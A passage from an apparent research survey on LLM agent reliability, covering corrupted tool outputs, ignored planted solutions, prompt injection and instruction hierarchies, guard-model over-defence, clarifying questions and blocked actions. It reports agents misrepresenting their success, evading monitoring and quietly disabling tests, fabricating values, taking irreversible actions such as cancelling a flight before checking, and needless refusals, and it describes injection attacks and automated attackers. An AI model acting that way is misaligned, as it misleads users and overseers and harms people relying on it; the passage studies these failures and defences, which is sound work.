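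More capable models did somewhat better. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the corrupted answer about half the time. On the questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted it 33–40% of the time.

In the calculation test, the software multiplied every number the program printed by a hidden factor. Models adopted 56.3% of the wrong results that had the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed, so they were applying some plausibility check. Because the factor stayed the same throughout each problem, an agent could have exposed the fault by having the program print the number 1. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers from the program, but only 1.8% when the same numbers appeared in the user's message instead. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompt for the tool version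 included an instruction to use the program, but it shows that the models could resist these errors in some circumstances.

Errors from several tools can combine. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact with one tool and calculating with it using another. Accuracy was about 98% when both tools worked and 20–26% when both returned corrupted results.

### Useful clues that agents leave unused

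Agents also pass over useful information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that left a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the researchers put a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, they added a command to the help page with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

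| Benchmark | Runs in which the solution appeared | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. On Terminal-Bench, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of the original tasks and 55.9% of those with a planted solution. It could have solved far more by opening the solution file every time. In AppWorld, the note appeared in 97.5% of its runs, and it called the command in 0.5%.

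Engländer and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was less likely to use a planted solution when it had a dedicated file editor. They ran the model on SWE-Bench with and without the editor, using two different programs to connect it to its tools. With the editor, use of the planted solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in the other. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing straight away instead of looking around first. Removing the editor would be a poor remedy because the agent solved more tasks with it in both programs, and about four times as many in one.

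Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of discovered solutions it used on Terminal-Bench from 17.7% to 45.7%. In AppWorld, the share stayed near zero at every setting.

Narrow training had the opposite effect. The team trained copies of one model on different kinds of task and tested them in AppWorld. The copy trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for a copy trained on varied command-line work. But the AppWorld-trained copy used the planted command less often (3.7% against 6.3%), and when both had ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more. Narrow training may teach a routine that usually works but fails in much the same way each time.

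### Restraint or inattention

An agent that doesn't use a planted answer may be behaving properly. The user asked it to do the task, and a file containing the answer could be part of a test or belong to someone else. A conspicuous file may also resemble an embedded instruction, which is text in a tool output that tells the agent to do something but doesn't come from its user or operator. Agents have good reason to distrust such instructions.

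To test this objection, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning in the three steps after each time they saw a solution and didn't use it. It found no case of an agent suspecting a trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in 0.2–4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. For gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the approximate figures per 100 runs are as follows.

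| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The solution never appeared | 19 |
| The agent used it | 37 |
| It appeared, but the agent's reasoning never mentioned it | 22 |
| The agent mentioned it and moved on without a plan to use it | 20 |
| The agent preferred its own approach | 2 |

Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, since a model may leave out what influenced it. The experiment's design gives better reasons to doubt the objection on Terminal-Bench. Agents there were told in the prompt that they "must investigate every file" they discovered, so leaving this one unopened broke an instruction. Opening the file counted as use, even if the agent then decided not to copy from it. Saving the solution as README.md, a name that agents routinely open, made almost no difference. Use rose from 37% to 53% when the researchers added a message at the moment of discovery asking the agent to reflect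 on whether anything it had seen was relevant. An agent declining on principle would have had little reason to change its behavior after such a general reminder.

The objection is stronger for SWE-Bench and AppWorld, where the prompts didn't tell agents to inspect everything they found. A fairer test would plant a clue that an agent could hardly be right to ignore, perhaps a note that the sales table moved to another database last month.

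### Noticing without acting

gpt-oss-120b seems not to have registered the solution in the 22 runs where it never mentioned it, but it dismissed the solution in the 20 runs where it mentioned it and moved on. Dismissals were even more common in some of the tests with corrupted results. Yang and colleagues found that when two reasoning versions of Qwen3 adopted a wrong calculation, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88–96% of cases and stated the correct value in 64–73%. Other models' reasoning mentioned conflicts much less often, but the researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted corrupted content warned the user, and one model, Muse Glimmer, wrote most of those.

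Models' internal activity also contained signs of the fault. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate correct results from corrupted ones, based on the activity in three models just after a calculation came back. They used only cases in which the model accepted the result. In all three models, the classifier scored a corrupted result higher than a correct one more than 99% of the time. The models may not have been able to use this information, but their errors did not come from a complete failure to register the fault.

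Teams of agents show a similar gap. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and hindsight may have made the evidence look clearer than it was at the time. Successful runs might also contain contradictions that agents ignored without harm.

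An agent can notice a fault only by comparing a result with what it expected. To act on the fault, it must also judge that the difference matters, find something else to do and abandon its planned step. The usual training rewards discourage this, as they do abstention, and prompts often offer no alternative to answering. Sethi and colleagues found that none of the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Even an agent that reports a problem may carry on. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a model told the user that a word-counting tool was missing, then completed the later steps anyway.

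More reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with versions of the same models that reasoned less. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. Both differences call for some caution, because the judge would have missed any doubts that a model kept to its private reasoning, and an agent that accepted a wrong value and moved on to its next step counted as having changed its action.

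Kaynar and colleagues found a clearer benefit from written reasoning. When they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Reasoning therefore helped those agents admit they had no reliable answer, but did not help them find one.

### Remedies and their side effects

The studies tried several remedies, but these are hard to rank because each study counted a different kind of error. The search figures for prompts and labels are averages over six models, while the figures for preference training come from Qwen3-30B alone.

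| Remedy | Study | Errors before and after | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to compare results with prior knowledge | Yang and colleagues | Corrupted search results adopted: 75.4% to 67.6% | Accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9% |
| Prompt to run a different search after a conflict | Yang and colleagues | Same measure: 75.4% to 70.0% | Accuracy stayed at 94.2% |
| "Low" reliability label on search results | Yang and colleagues | Same measure: 75.4% to 70.3% | Not tested on correct results |
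| Preference training | Yang and colleagues | Same measure: 83.1% to 78.4% | Accuracy with correct results fell from 92.8% to 91.1% |
| Prompt never to make up values | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabricated answers: 17.3% to 13.7% | Correct answers fell from 45.6% to 44.9% |
| Second model with code checks | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabricated answers: 17.3% to 10.8% | Correct answers rose to 56.3%, with about six extra model calls per run |
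| Required status line | Sethi and colleagues | Dishonest responses: 14.1% to 0.9% | Not tested on usable results |

The status line had by far the largest effect. The instruction requires the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before it answers, and lists what counts as a failure, such as an empty result or a redacted placeholder. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. Asking the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, left 6.5% of responses dishonest. Kraishan likewise found that a line asking agents to check each result did not change how often they noticed faults. The researchers conclude that models need an explicit alternative to answering, and these comparisons support that conclusion.

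However, the test could not measure false alarms, because every result in it was unusable. A model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. Before relying on the status line, a developer would need to try it on ordinary results and count how many good ones the model rejects. The instruction was also less effective with prompts from existing frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, it cut dishonest responses from 28.3% to 6.1% on the topics reserved for the final test.

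A developer might instead change the tool so that ordinary code turns empty, redacted or unreadable results into explicit errors, a kind of failure the model already reports honestly. Sethi and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. It would work only for faults that code can recognise, so a plausible wrong number would still reach the model without an error.

Prompts to compare or verify had smaller effects in the search test, partly because the software also altered the new results when an agent searched again. On the real web, a second search would often find a source with the right answer, so the advice to verify may be more useful there than it was in the test. With the calculation tool, the same advice cut adoption of wrong results from 40.2% to 30.4% without reducing accuracy when the tool's results were correct.

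Explicitly labeling results as unreliable did little to stop agents from adopting them. Agents adopted 70.3% of corrupted results labeled "Low" and 74.9% of those labeled "High". To attach such labels, providers would also need to know which results were unreliable, which is usually the hard part.

Further training did not help in two studies. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on successful examples, some of which showed a model resisting a corrupted result. The trained model adopted corrupted results more often (78.6%, up from 68.8%), and its accuracy with correct results fell from 94.5% to 85.6%. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to make use of unexpected information, and none increased their use of planted solutions. A prompt telling agents to explore and to examine every file worked better, raising use of the planted solutions on Terminal-Bench from 23.1%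 to 37.1% and the share of original tasks solved from 40.0% to 44.5%. Opening every file is practical in a small folder but would take far too long in a large one.

Directly changing a model's internal activity can make an agent reject nearly every tool result. Yang and colleagues shifted Qwen3-30B's activity in the direction associated with corrupted results. A weak shift reduced the share of wrong calculations the model adopted from 58% to 45%, and its accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. A shift four times as strong reduced the share of wrong results it adopted to 3%, but its accuracy with correct ones fell to 10%.

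The second model that Kaynar and colleagues tested starts reviewing the agent's steps once an error message appears, and can send the agent corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the answer's values appear in any tool output and recalculates simple totals. The model then checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. In an earlier version, the model judged whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. Code checks made the reviews more reliable, though not for every agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

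The monitor was weakest on partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In more than two-thirds of those runs, it never intervened because no error message had appeared. The final check could not help much either, because a total calculated from the received rows is consistent with them. The instruction never to make up values also failed, because as far as the agent could tell, it had not made any up. For the June report, a more useful check would be to count the month's sales in the database and compare that count with the 500 rows received.

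## Instructions found inside web pages and files

Web pages, emails and files often contain instructions. Most are harmless, such as installation notes or a colleague's request for a reply by Friday. But attackers also plant instructions in the hope that an agent will obey them, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent should not obey these planted instructions, but it should still use any information they contain.

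### A warning and a command in one line

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to get a program's tests working, and the obvious next step is to run a script. A note beside the script reads "do not run this script, it deletes the database". The note contains both a command and a factual claim. The agent does not have to obey the command, since anyone might have written it, but the claim could be true, and the agent can check it by opening the script.

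| Text in the file | Agent that obeys every line | Agent that discards every line | Agent that treats the line as a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warning that a script deletes the database | Leaves the script alone | Deletes the database | Reads the script and leaves it alone |
| False warning about a security scan | Skips the scan | Runs the scan | Reads the scan's code and runs it |
| Request to send customer records to a stranger | Leaks the records | Sends nothing | Sends nothing and tells the user |

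A warning can be worth checking even if most warnings are false. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000,000 scripts would delete a database, and that half of those carry a warning. Suppose also that one in every 1,000 harmless scripts carries a warning, perhaps because somebody copied it from another file. Of the roughly 1,050 warnings the agent would see, 50 would be true, so a script with a warning has a 4.8% chance of being destructive, compared with 0.01% for scripts in general. If restoring a database takes 2,000 minutes, running a script with a warning loses 95 minutes on average, and running an average script loses 0.2. So it is worth taking a minute to read a script that has a warning, but not one that doesn't.

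When an agent finds a note in a web page or file warning of some danger, it must check the warning without relying on the note. If the note also recommends a program to confirm the danger, running that program would mean following another embedded instruction.

### Ranking the sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 to settle conflicts between instructions from different sources. It ranked the model provider's system message first, the user's message second and tool output last (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., *IH-Challenge*, 2026). OpenAI later placed the developer, who builds an application on the model, between the provider and the user.

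Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if at least one response remains, and otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

If a user asks for a summary only in French and the web page contains a request for one only in German, no response satisfies both, so the model drops the page's request. But if the page contains a request to add a link to another site, a French summary with the link satisfies both, so a model that applied the formula literally would add it. To prevent this, the model has to infer that the user would not want the link, or the developer has to give tool outputs no authority.

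The ranking also cannot show whether a claim is true. A user's instruction to run the script outranks the note, but the user may not know that the script deletes the database.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI addresses both problems in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat instructions in tool outputs as information. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks tool outputs and quoted text lowest, with "no authority by default".

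Users can still give such text authority, sometimes without saying so. Someone who asks an agent to add a feature to a program normally expects it to follow the project's README file. OpenAI therefore tells its models to ignore embedded instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user prominently what it assumed. The model should also consider where the text came from, trusting a file of agent instructions in the project's folder more than a stray file among the user's downloads, and not trusting a random web page at all.

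Under these rules, the coding agent could leave the script alone if the task didn't need it, since skipping an unnecessary step is low-risk. If the user had explicitly asked it to run the script, the agent should mention the note and ask first. An agent may still need to ask even when the user has explicitly told it to follow a page. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but some of the steps would weaken the accounts' security. The agent should point these out and wait for confirmation.

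OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking of sources "remains fundamentally unchanged". However, manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk. OpenAI also moved the principle of limiting side effects to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

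*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an agent that pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The example comes from the Model Spec's new section on context, which includes tool results. Under that section, models should weigh the usefulness of a piece of context against the risk that it is out of date or that they have misunderstood it. New bank details are usually genuine and are not phrased as a command, but an agent that simply accepts them sends the money wherever the sender wants, which is occasionally disastrous. Cornelißen notes that the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI acknowledges its released models do not yet fully match it.

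Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider their presence when deciding how to carry out the user's wishes. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool more than an unreliable website.

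### Training models to follow the ranking

Guo and colleagues identify three difficulties in training a model to respect the ranking of instructions. The model may fail a test because the task is too hard, even though it ranked the instructions correctly. Conflicts between instructions can be subtle, so a language model grading the answers may reward the wrong ones. And the model may learn a shortcut, such as refusing any request that mentions a password.

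The IH-Challenge training set uses simple tasks that ordinary code can grade. Each has a high-ranking instruction, such as a requirement to answer in a particular data format, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. During training, a second model fills the slot with a message meant to make the model being trained break the instruction. It tries several messages and revises them based on which ones work, so the attacks become harder to resist as the model being trained improves. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and refusing one counts as a failure.

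The team trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, the score rose from 44% to 100%. The gain on CyberSecEval 2, an outside test, was much smaller, from 88% to 91%. One side effect was a drop, from 71% to 66%, in how often graders preferred the model's answers in ordinary conversations to those of o1, an older OpenAI model.

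Another approach teaches the model to reason about how instructions rank before it answers. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite half of the user prompts in a training set so that they conflicted with the system prompt. To earn a reward, the model being trained had to work out whether there was a conflict, reject only the conflicting part and help with the rest. The method suits text that mixes useful and unwanted requests, but the experiments covered only system and user prompts. Guo and colleagues also consider the training set more likely to cause needless refusals, and note that its attacks don't change as the model improves.

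*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on pairs of better and worse responses. Its hierarchy has five levels, with the model provider's rules at the top and data and tool outputs, which have no authority to instruct, at the bottom. The training data comes from two public collections of requests, Alpaca and Dolly. Each request becomes the user's message, and about 40% of the examples also have accompanying text, which goes in the data level. A model often needs that text to answer the request, so these examples can discourage it from learning to ignore everything at the lowest level.

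OpenAI has since used an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its models and train them against those weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained this attacker through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. It did so partly because its latest models had already reached the top scores on the commonly used tests.

### How often models still follow hostile text

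OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks on the ranking and 97.13% against indirect attacks, which reach the model through outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 287 in 10,000 indirect attacks. Indirect attacks matter most for agents, which spend much of their time reading text written by strangers.

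An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, at least one of 10 attempts would succeed 25% of the time, and at least one of 24 about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one attack will probably resist a similar one. But attackers also learn from their failures, which a fixed set of test attacks does not capture.

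Guo and colleagues measured this by having 127 people attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks. The attackers could earn a bounty for succeeding and could revise each attack after seeing it fail.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second model checking responses | 43 | 7.1% |

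Only about 0.4% of individual attempts on the trained model succeeded, so it would look far safer in a test that counted attempts than in one that counted tasks. The team also trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of the trained model, and the attacker's success rate rose gradually throughout its training. The perfect score on OpenAI's internal test therefore applies only to the attacks in that test. These experiments used simple conflicts between instructions rather than agents reading web pages, so the percentages do not measure how often a working agent would obey a hostile page.

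### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Many developers place a guard model, a small classifier, in front of the agent to block suspicious text. Guard models can learn to react to individual words. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that two of them, ProtectAIv2 and Prompt-Guard, classified a harmless sentence as an attack because it contained the word "ignore". The paper calls this over-defence and introduces a test set for it, NotInject, which contains only harmless prompts, each with one to three words common in attacks.

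*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents LLaDA-Guard, reports results for newer guard models. The table gives the share of NotInject prompts that each guard wrongly flagged.

| Guard model | Prompts with one trigger word | Prompts with three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% |
| Llama-Guard 4 | 0% | 2.7% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 0% | 0.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |

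The percentages imply about 113 prompts in each column, so Granite's 10.6% is 12 prompts and Llama-Guard 3's 0.9% is one. False alarms are avoidable on this test, but a guard that never flagged anything would also score 0%. The guards in the table are general safety filters that look for many kinds of harmful content, so a low rate here doesn't show that they would catch a hostile instruction in a file.

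NotInject's prompts also lack the context a real agent would see. *CAPTURE* (2025) places the same trigger words in harmless requests with relevant context, across six subject areas. It provides 339 such examples for training and 171 for validation and testing. *CAPTURE* also trains separate guards for questions about Python programming, films and shares, using attacks and harmless look-alikes from each guard's own subject. This makes the guard more likely to learn more than a list of suspicious words, but someone must collect examples for each subject.

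The note about the script shows why over-rejection can be dangerous as well as annoying. It contains a blunt order and mentions deleting a database, so an oversensitive guard might remove it before the agent sees the warning.

### Reducing both errors

Training a model to resist hostile text can make it reject more harmless text, as Guo and colleagues found when they left harmless text that looks hostile out of their training set.

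| Training | Kept to the higher-ranking instruction | Handled harmless requests correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-5-Mini) | 84.1% | 85% |
| All tasks | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| All tasks except harmless look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% |

The original model's 85% is the average of its scores on the two tests of harmless requests. Leaving out the look-alikes prevented another 1.6 failures per hundred attacks but caused 11.9 more errors per hundred harmless requests. It also cut the model's helpfulness score on a separate set of safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. If one message in 100 were hostile, leaving them out would be worthwhile only if obeying an attack were more than 700 times as bad as mishandling a harmless request. The true figure would be lower, because the harmless requests in these tests are deliberately misleading and ordinary text would cause fewer errors.

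Training on all the tasks improved both averages. This is the best evidence here that a developer can reduce both errors together. But the gain on harmless requests came entirely from tasks like those in training, where the score rose from 79% to 100%. On harmless requests from TensorTrust, a separate data set based on an online game, the score fell from 91% to 90%. The training therefore did not make the model more cautious in general, but there is little sign that it made the model better at recognising unfamiliar harmless text.

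Adding more defences around the model gave mixed results. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the untrusted text, or having a second model rewrite the answers, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and slightly less capable. With the trained model, these defences brought little extra robustness and a larger loss of capability, and some made both worse. The second model that checked responses helped against the human attackers, so a developer who tested it only on fixed attacks might wrongly discard it.

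Developers can also limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, favour boundaries that the surrounding software enforces over ones that exist only in the prompt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* likewise recommends that code check every tool call against the user's permissions, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive operations. With these limits in place, a guard can also safely block less harmless text. If a hijacking causes a loss of 1,000 units and blocking a useful passage causes a loss of 1, the guard should block any passage with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hostile. If the limits reduce the loss from a hijacking to 50 units, the threshold rises to about 2%, and the agent can read many more genuine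 warnings.

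## Unclear requests and blocked actions

An agent can safely refuse commands from a stranger's web page, but it can't safely dismiss its own user's request just because the wording is unclear. When a request is vague, contradicts itself or leaves out a detail, the agent can guess what the user meant, ask, or stop. If it guesses without telling the user, it has ignored the problem. Agents face a similar choice when a file, website or program blocks an action.

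### Which gaps matter

Suppose a user writes, "Tidy the project folder and send the client the latest report. The old stuff can go, but keep all of last year's work." Last year's work includes some old drafts, and two files could be the latest report.

| Gap | Result of a wrong guess | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the folder for old files | The user renames it in seconds | Guess |
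| Whether last year's drafts count as "old stuff" or as work to keep | The user moves a few files back | Guess, and mention it |
| Whether "can go" means delete or archive | Deleting may destroy the only copy | Archive, which does no lasting harm either way |
| Which report is the latest | The client reads the wrong figures | Ask |

The agent may have no idea what folder name the user would like, but be 80% sure which report is the latest. Asking about either might take the user five minutes. If the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong name, and renaming the folder takes half a minute, guessing the name wastes 15 seconds on average. If sending the wrong report takes two hours to fix, guessing the report wastes 24 minutes on average. The agent should therefore choose a folder name itself and ask which report to send, even though it is more sure about the report.

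Gaps in a request matter most when the possible readings lead to different actions and the wrong action is hard to undo. If one action is acceptable under every reading, as archiving is here, the agent doesn't need an answer. If the user is away, the agent can finish the tidying and leave the report unsent.

### Gaps that appear partway through a task

The agent in this example would not know there were two possible reports until it listed the folder. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps like this as they work. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks that the best models could usually solve, and had trained annotators remove or obscure three to five pieces of information in each.

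About 42% of the gaps are missing details, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't state how quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. An agent could ask questions of a colleague simulated by a language model. If the agent's question targeted a gap, the colleague supplied the missing information. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question".

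The agent can find most of the gaps only by exploring the files or the database. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore, but 11% when it had only the written task. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The benchmark scores questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked

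recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a task with five gaps, an agent that resolves four of them with five questions scores 80%, while one that needs 50 questions to resolve the same four scores 14.5%. An agent that asks one useful question and guesses the rest scores 33%. The measure thus ranks asking far too many questions below asking very few, which suits a busy user but not one whose only copy of a file is at stake. It also weights every gap equally, so an agent doesn't score higher for saving its questions for gaps where a wrong guess would be hard to undo.

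When Trinh and colleagues supplied all the missing information, four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. The table shows results when models had to ask for that information.

| Model | Database tasks solved | Ask-F1 on database tasks | Programming tasks solved | Ask-F1 on programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 59% | 32% | 48% |
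| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 51% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 57% | 9% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 44% | 5% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 32% | 1% | 36% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on database tasks. Results can also change quickly from one model version to the next. In the table, GPT-5.4 solved 1% of the programming tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 32%.

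A higher Ask-F1 does not guarantee more finished tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest Ask-F1 on database tasks because 69% of its questions were useful, but it resolved only 52% of the gaps. The two Claude models resolved 61–63% of the gaps and solved more tasks, but they also asked more needless questions.

The simulated colleague was also stricter than most real ones. It rejected broad questions, and when a question covered several gaps, it filled at most one. A real colleague would often have given a useful reply, so the benchmark probably understates how helpful the agents' questions would be in practice.

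### How models fail to ask

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and found a different pattern in each company's models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 seldom detected that information was missing and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to find places with "stable economic conditions", although according to the notes supplied with the database, the column did not exist. GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although the average task had four gaps.

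Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many overly broad questions. It averaged 6.6 questions per database task, compared with 4.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, yet both resolved about 2.4 gaps per task. A user would therefore have faced about four useless questions per task from Gemini and two from Claude.

According to the paper, Claude recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 9 of the 20 database runs (45%) in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That is a small sample, and Claude had no way to ask in those runs. When it could ask, it submitted despite clear evidence of failure in 8 of 20 runs with these failures, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3 Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini. The other models therefore also did this when they could ask, though only Claude stated outright that a task was infeasible.

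### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3 32B, an open model, to see whether training could help. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also earned points equal to the fraction of the gaps it had asked about. The team trained separate copies on 120 database tasks and 120 programming tasks, then tested each copy on 30 new tasks of each kind.

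Both copies asked more useful questions, overlooked fewer gaps and solved more tasks of the kind they had trained on. The copy trained on database tasks also asked better questions about programming, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it could not resolve alone, rather than learning a list of details that database questions tend to omit. The gains on the other kind of task support this, but the test included only 30 tasks of each kind.

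As with the rewards for abstaining, the size of the penalty determines how sure the model should be before it asks. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. Asking is worthwhile if the question has more than about a 15% chance of targeting a gap, so the model roughly breaks even with five or six useless questions for each useful one. A developer with impatient users would need a larger penalty. Every task also contained at least three gaps, so the results do not show how often the trained model would ask needless questions when a request was complete.

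### Acting before checking

*AgentAbstain* tests for needless caution as well as recklessness. It pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one that it should not, changing one detail of the request, the data or the tools. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The agent should hold back in the variant where the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025 as the approved version.

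The benchmark has 263 such pairs. In 166 of them, the agent can recognise the problem before it uses any tool, because a detail is missing, the action is ambiguous, the constraints conflict, the stakes are high or the agent lacks a tool it needs. In the other 97, the problem arises during the work, when a tool fails, two sources conflict or a new risk appears.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in one version and refuses or asks for clarification in the other. Agents that always act or always refuse therefore score zero, and an agent that chose at random would score at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at recognising when not to act, so developers cannot count on general progress to solve the problem.

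Some agents recognised the problem only after doing damage. One request was to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several models cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and told the user that rebooking had failed. Their final messages were accurate, but the user no longer had a flight. The models could have checked whether it was safe to cancel by looking up available seats first, which would not have changed the booking. The benchmark catches such cases by checking the log of tool calls as well as the agent's final message.

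Other agents recognise a constraint in time and go ahead anyway, as the agent with the missing word-counting tool did. This also happens outside benchmarks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, or roughly 170 sessions, and severely evaded monitoring in about the same share. In some of these sessions, an agent reasoned that it should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. An ordinary user would find many of these cases hard to spot.

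### When an action is blocked

An "access denied" message may result from a mistake in the settings or from a deliberate decision to keep the agent out. An agent that immediately looks for another route ignores the second possibility. But if it gives up at every refusal, it will abandon tasks it could have completed by trying again.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors with a benchmark called ImpasseBench. The benchmark introduces twelve kinds of fault, in four groups, into 102 programming tasks that agents could solve.

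| Fault | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | The agent cannot write to the folder that holds the program | Try the permitted fixes, then report that it needs help |
| Testing blocked | The agent can edit the program but cannot read its tests | Save the change and report that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | A command fails once and then works | Try again |
| Nothing to repair | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then tell the user |

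For each fault, the team defined in advance what an agent had to observe to have enough evidence to stop trying. In one run, the agent's edit failed, it found that an administrator owned the file, and the system refused its request to change the permissions. By the fifth step, it had enough evidence that only a person with more authority could restore access. On average, agents had enough evidence to stop after about 7.5 steps, in runs that could last up to 80.

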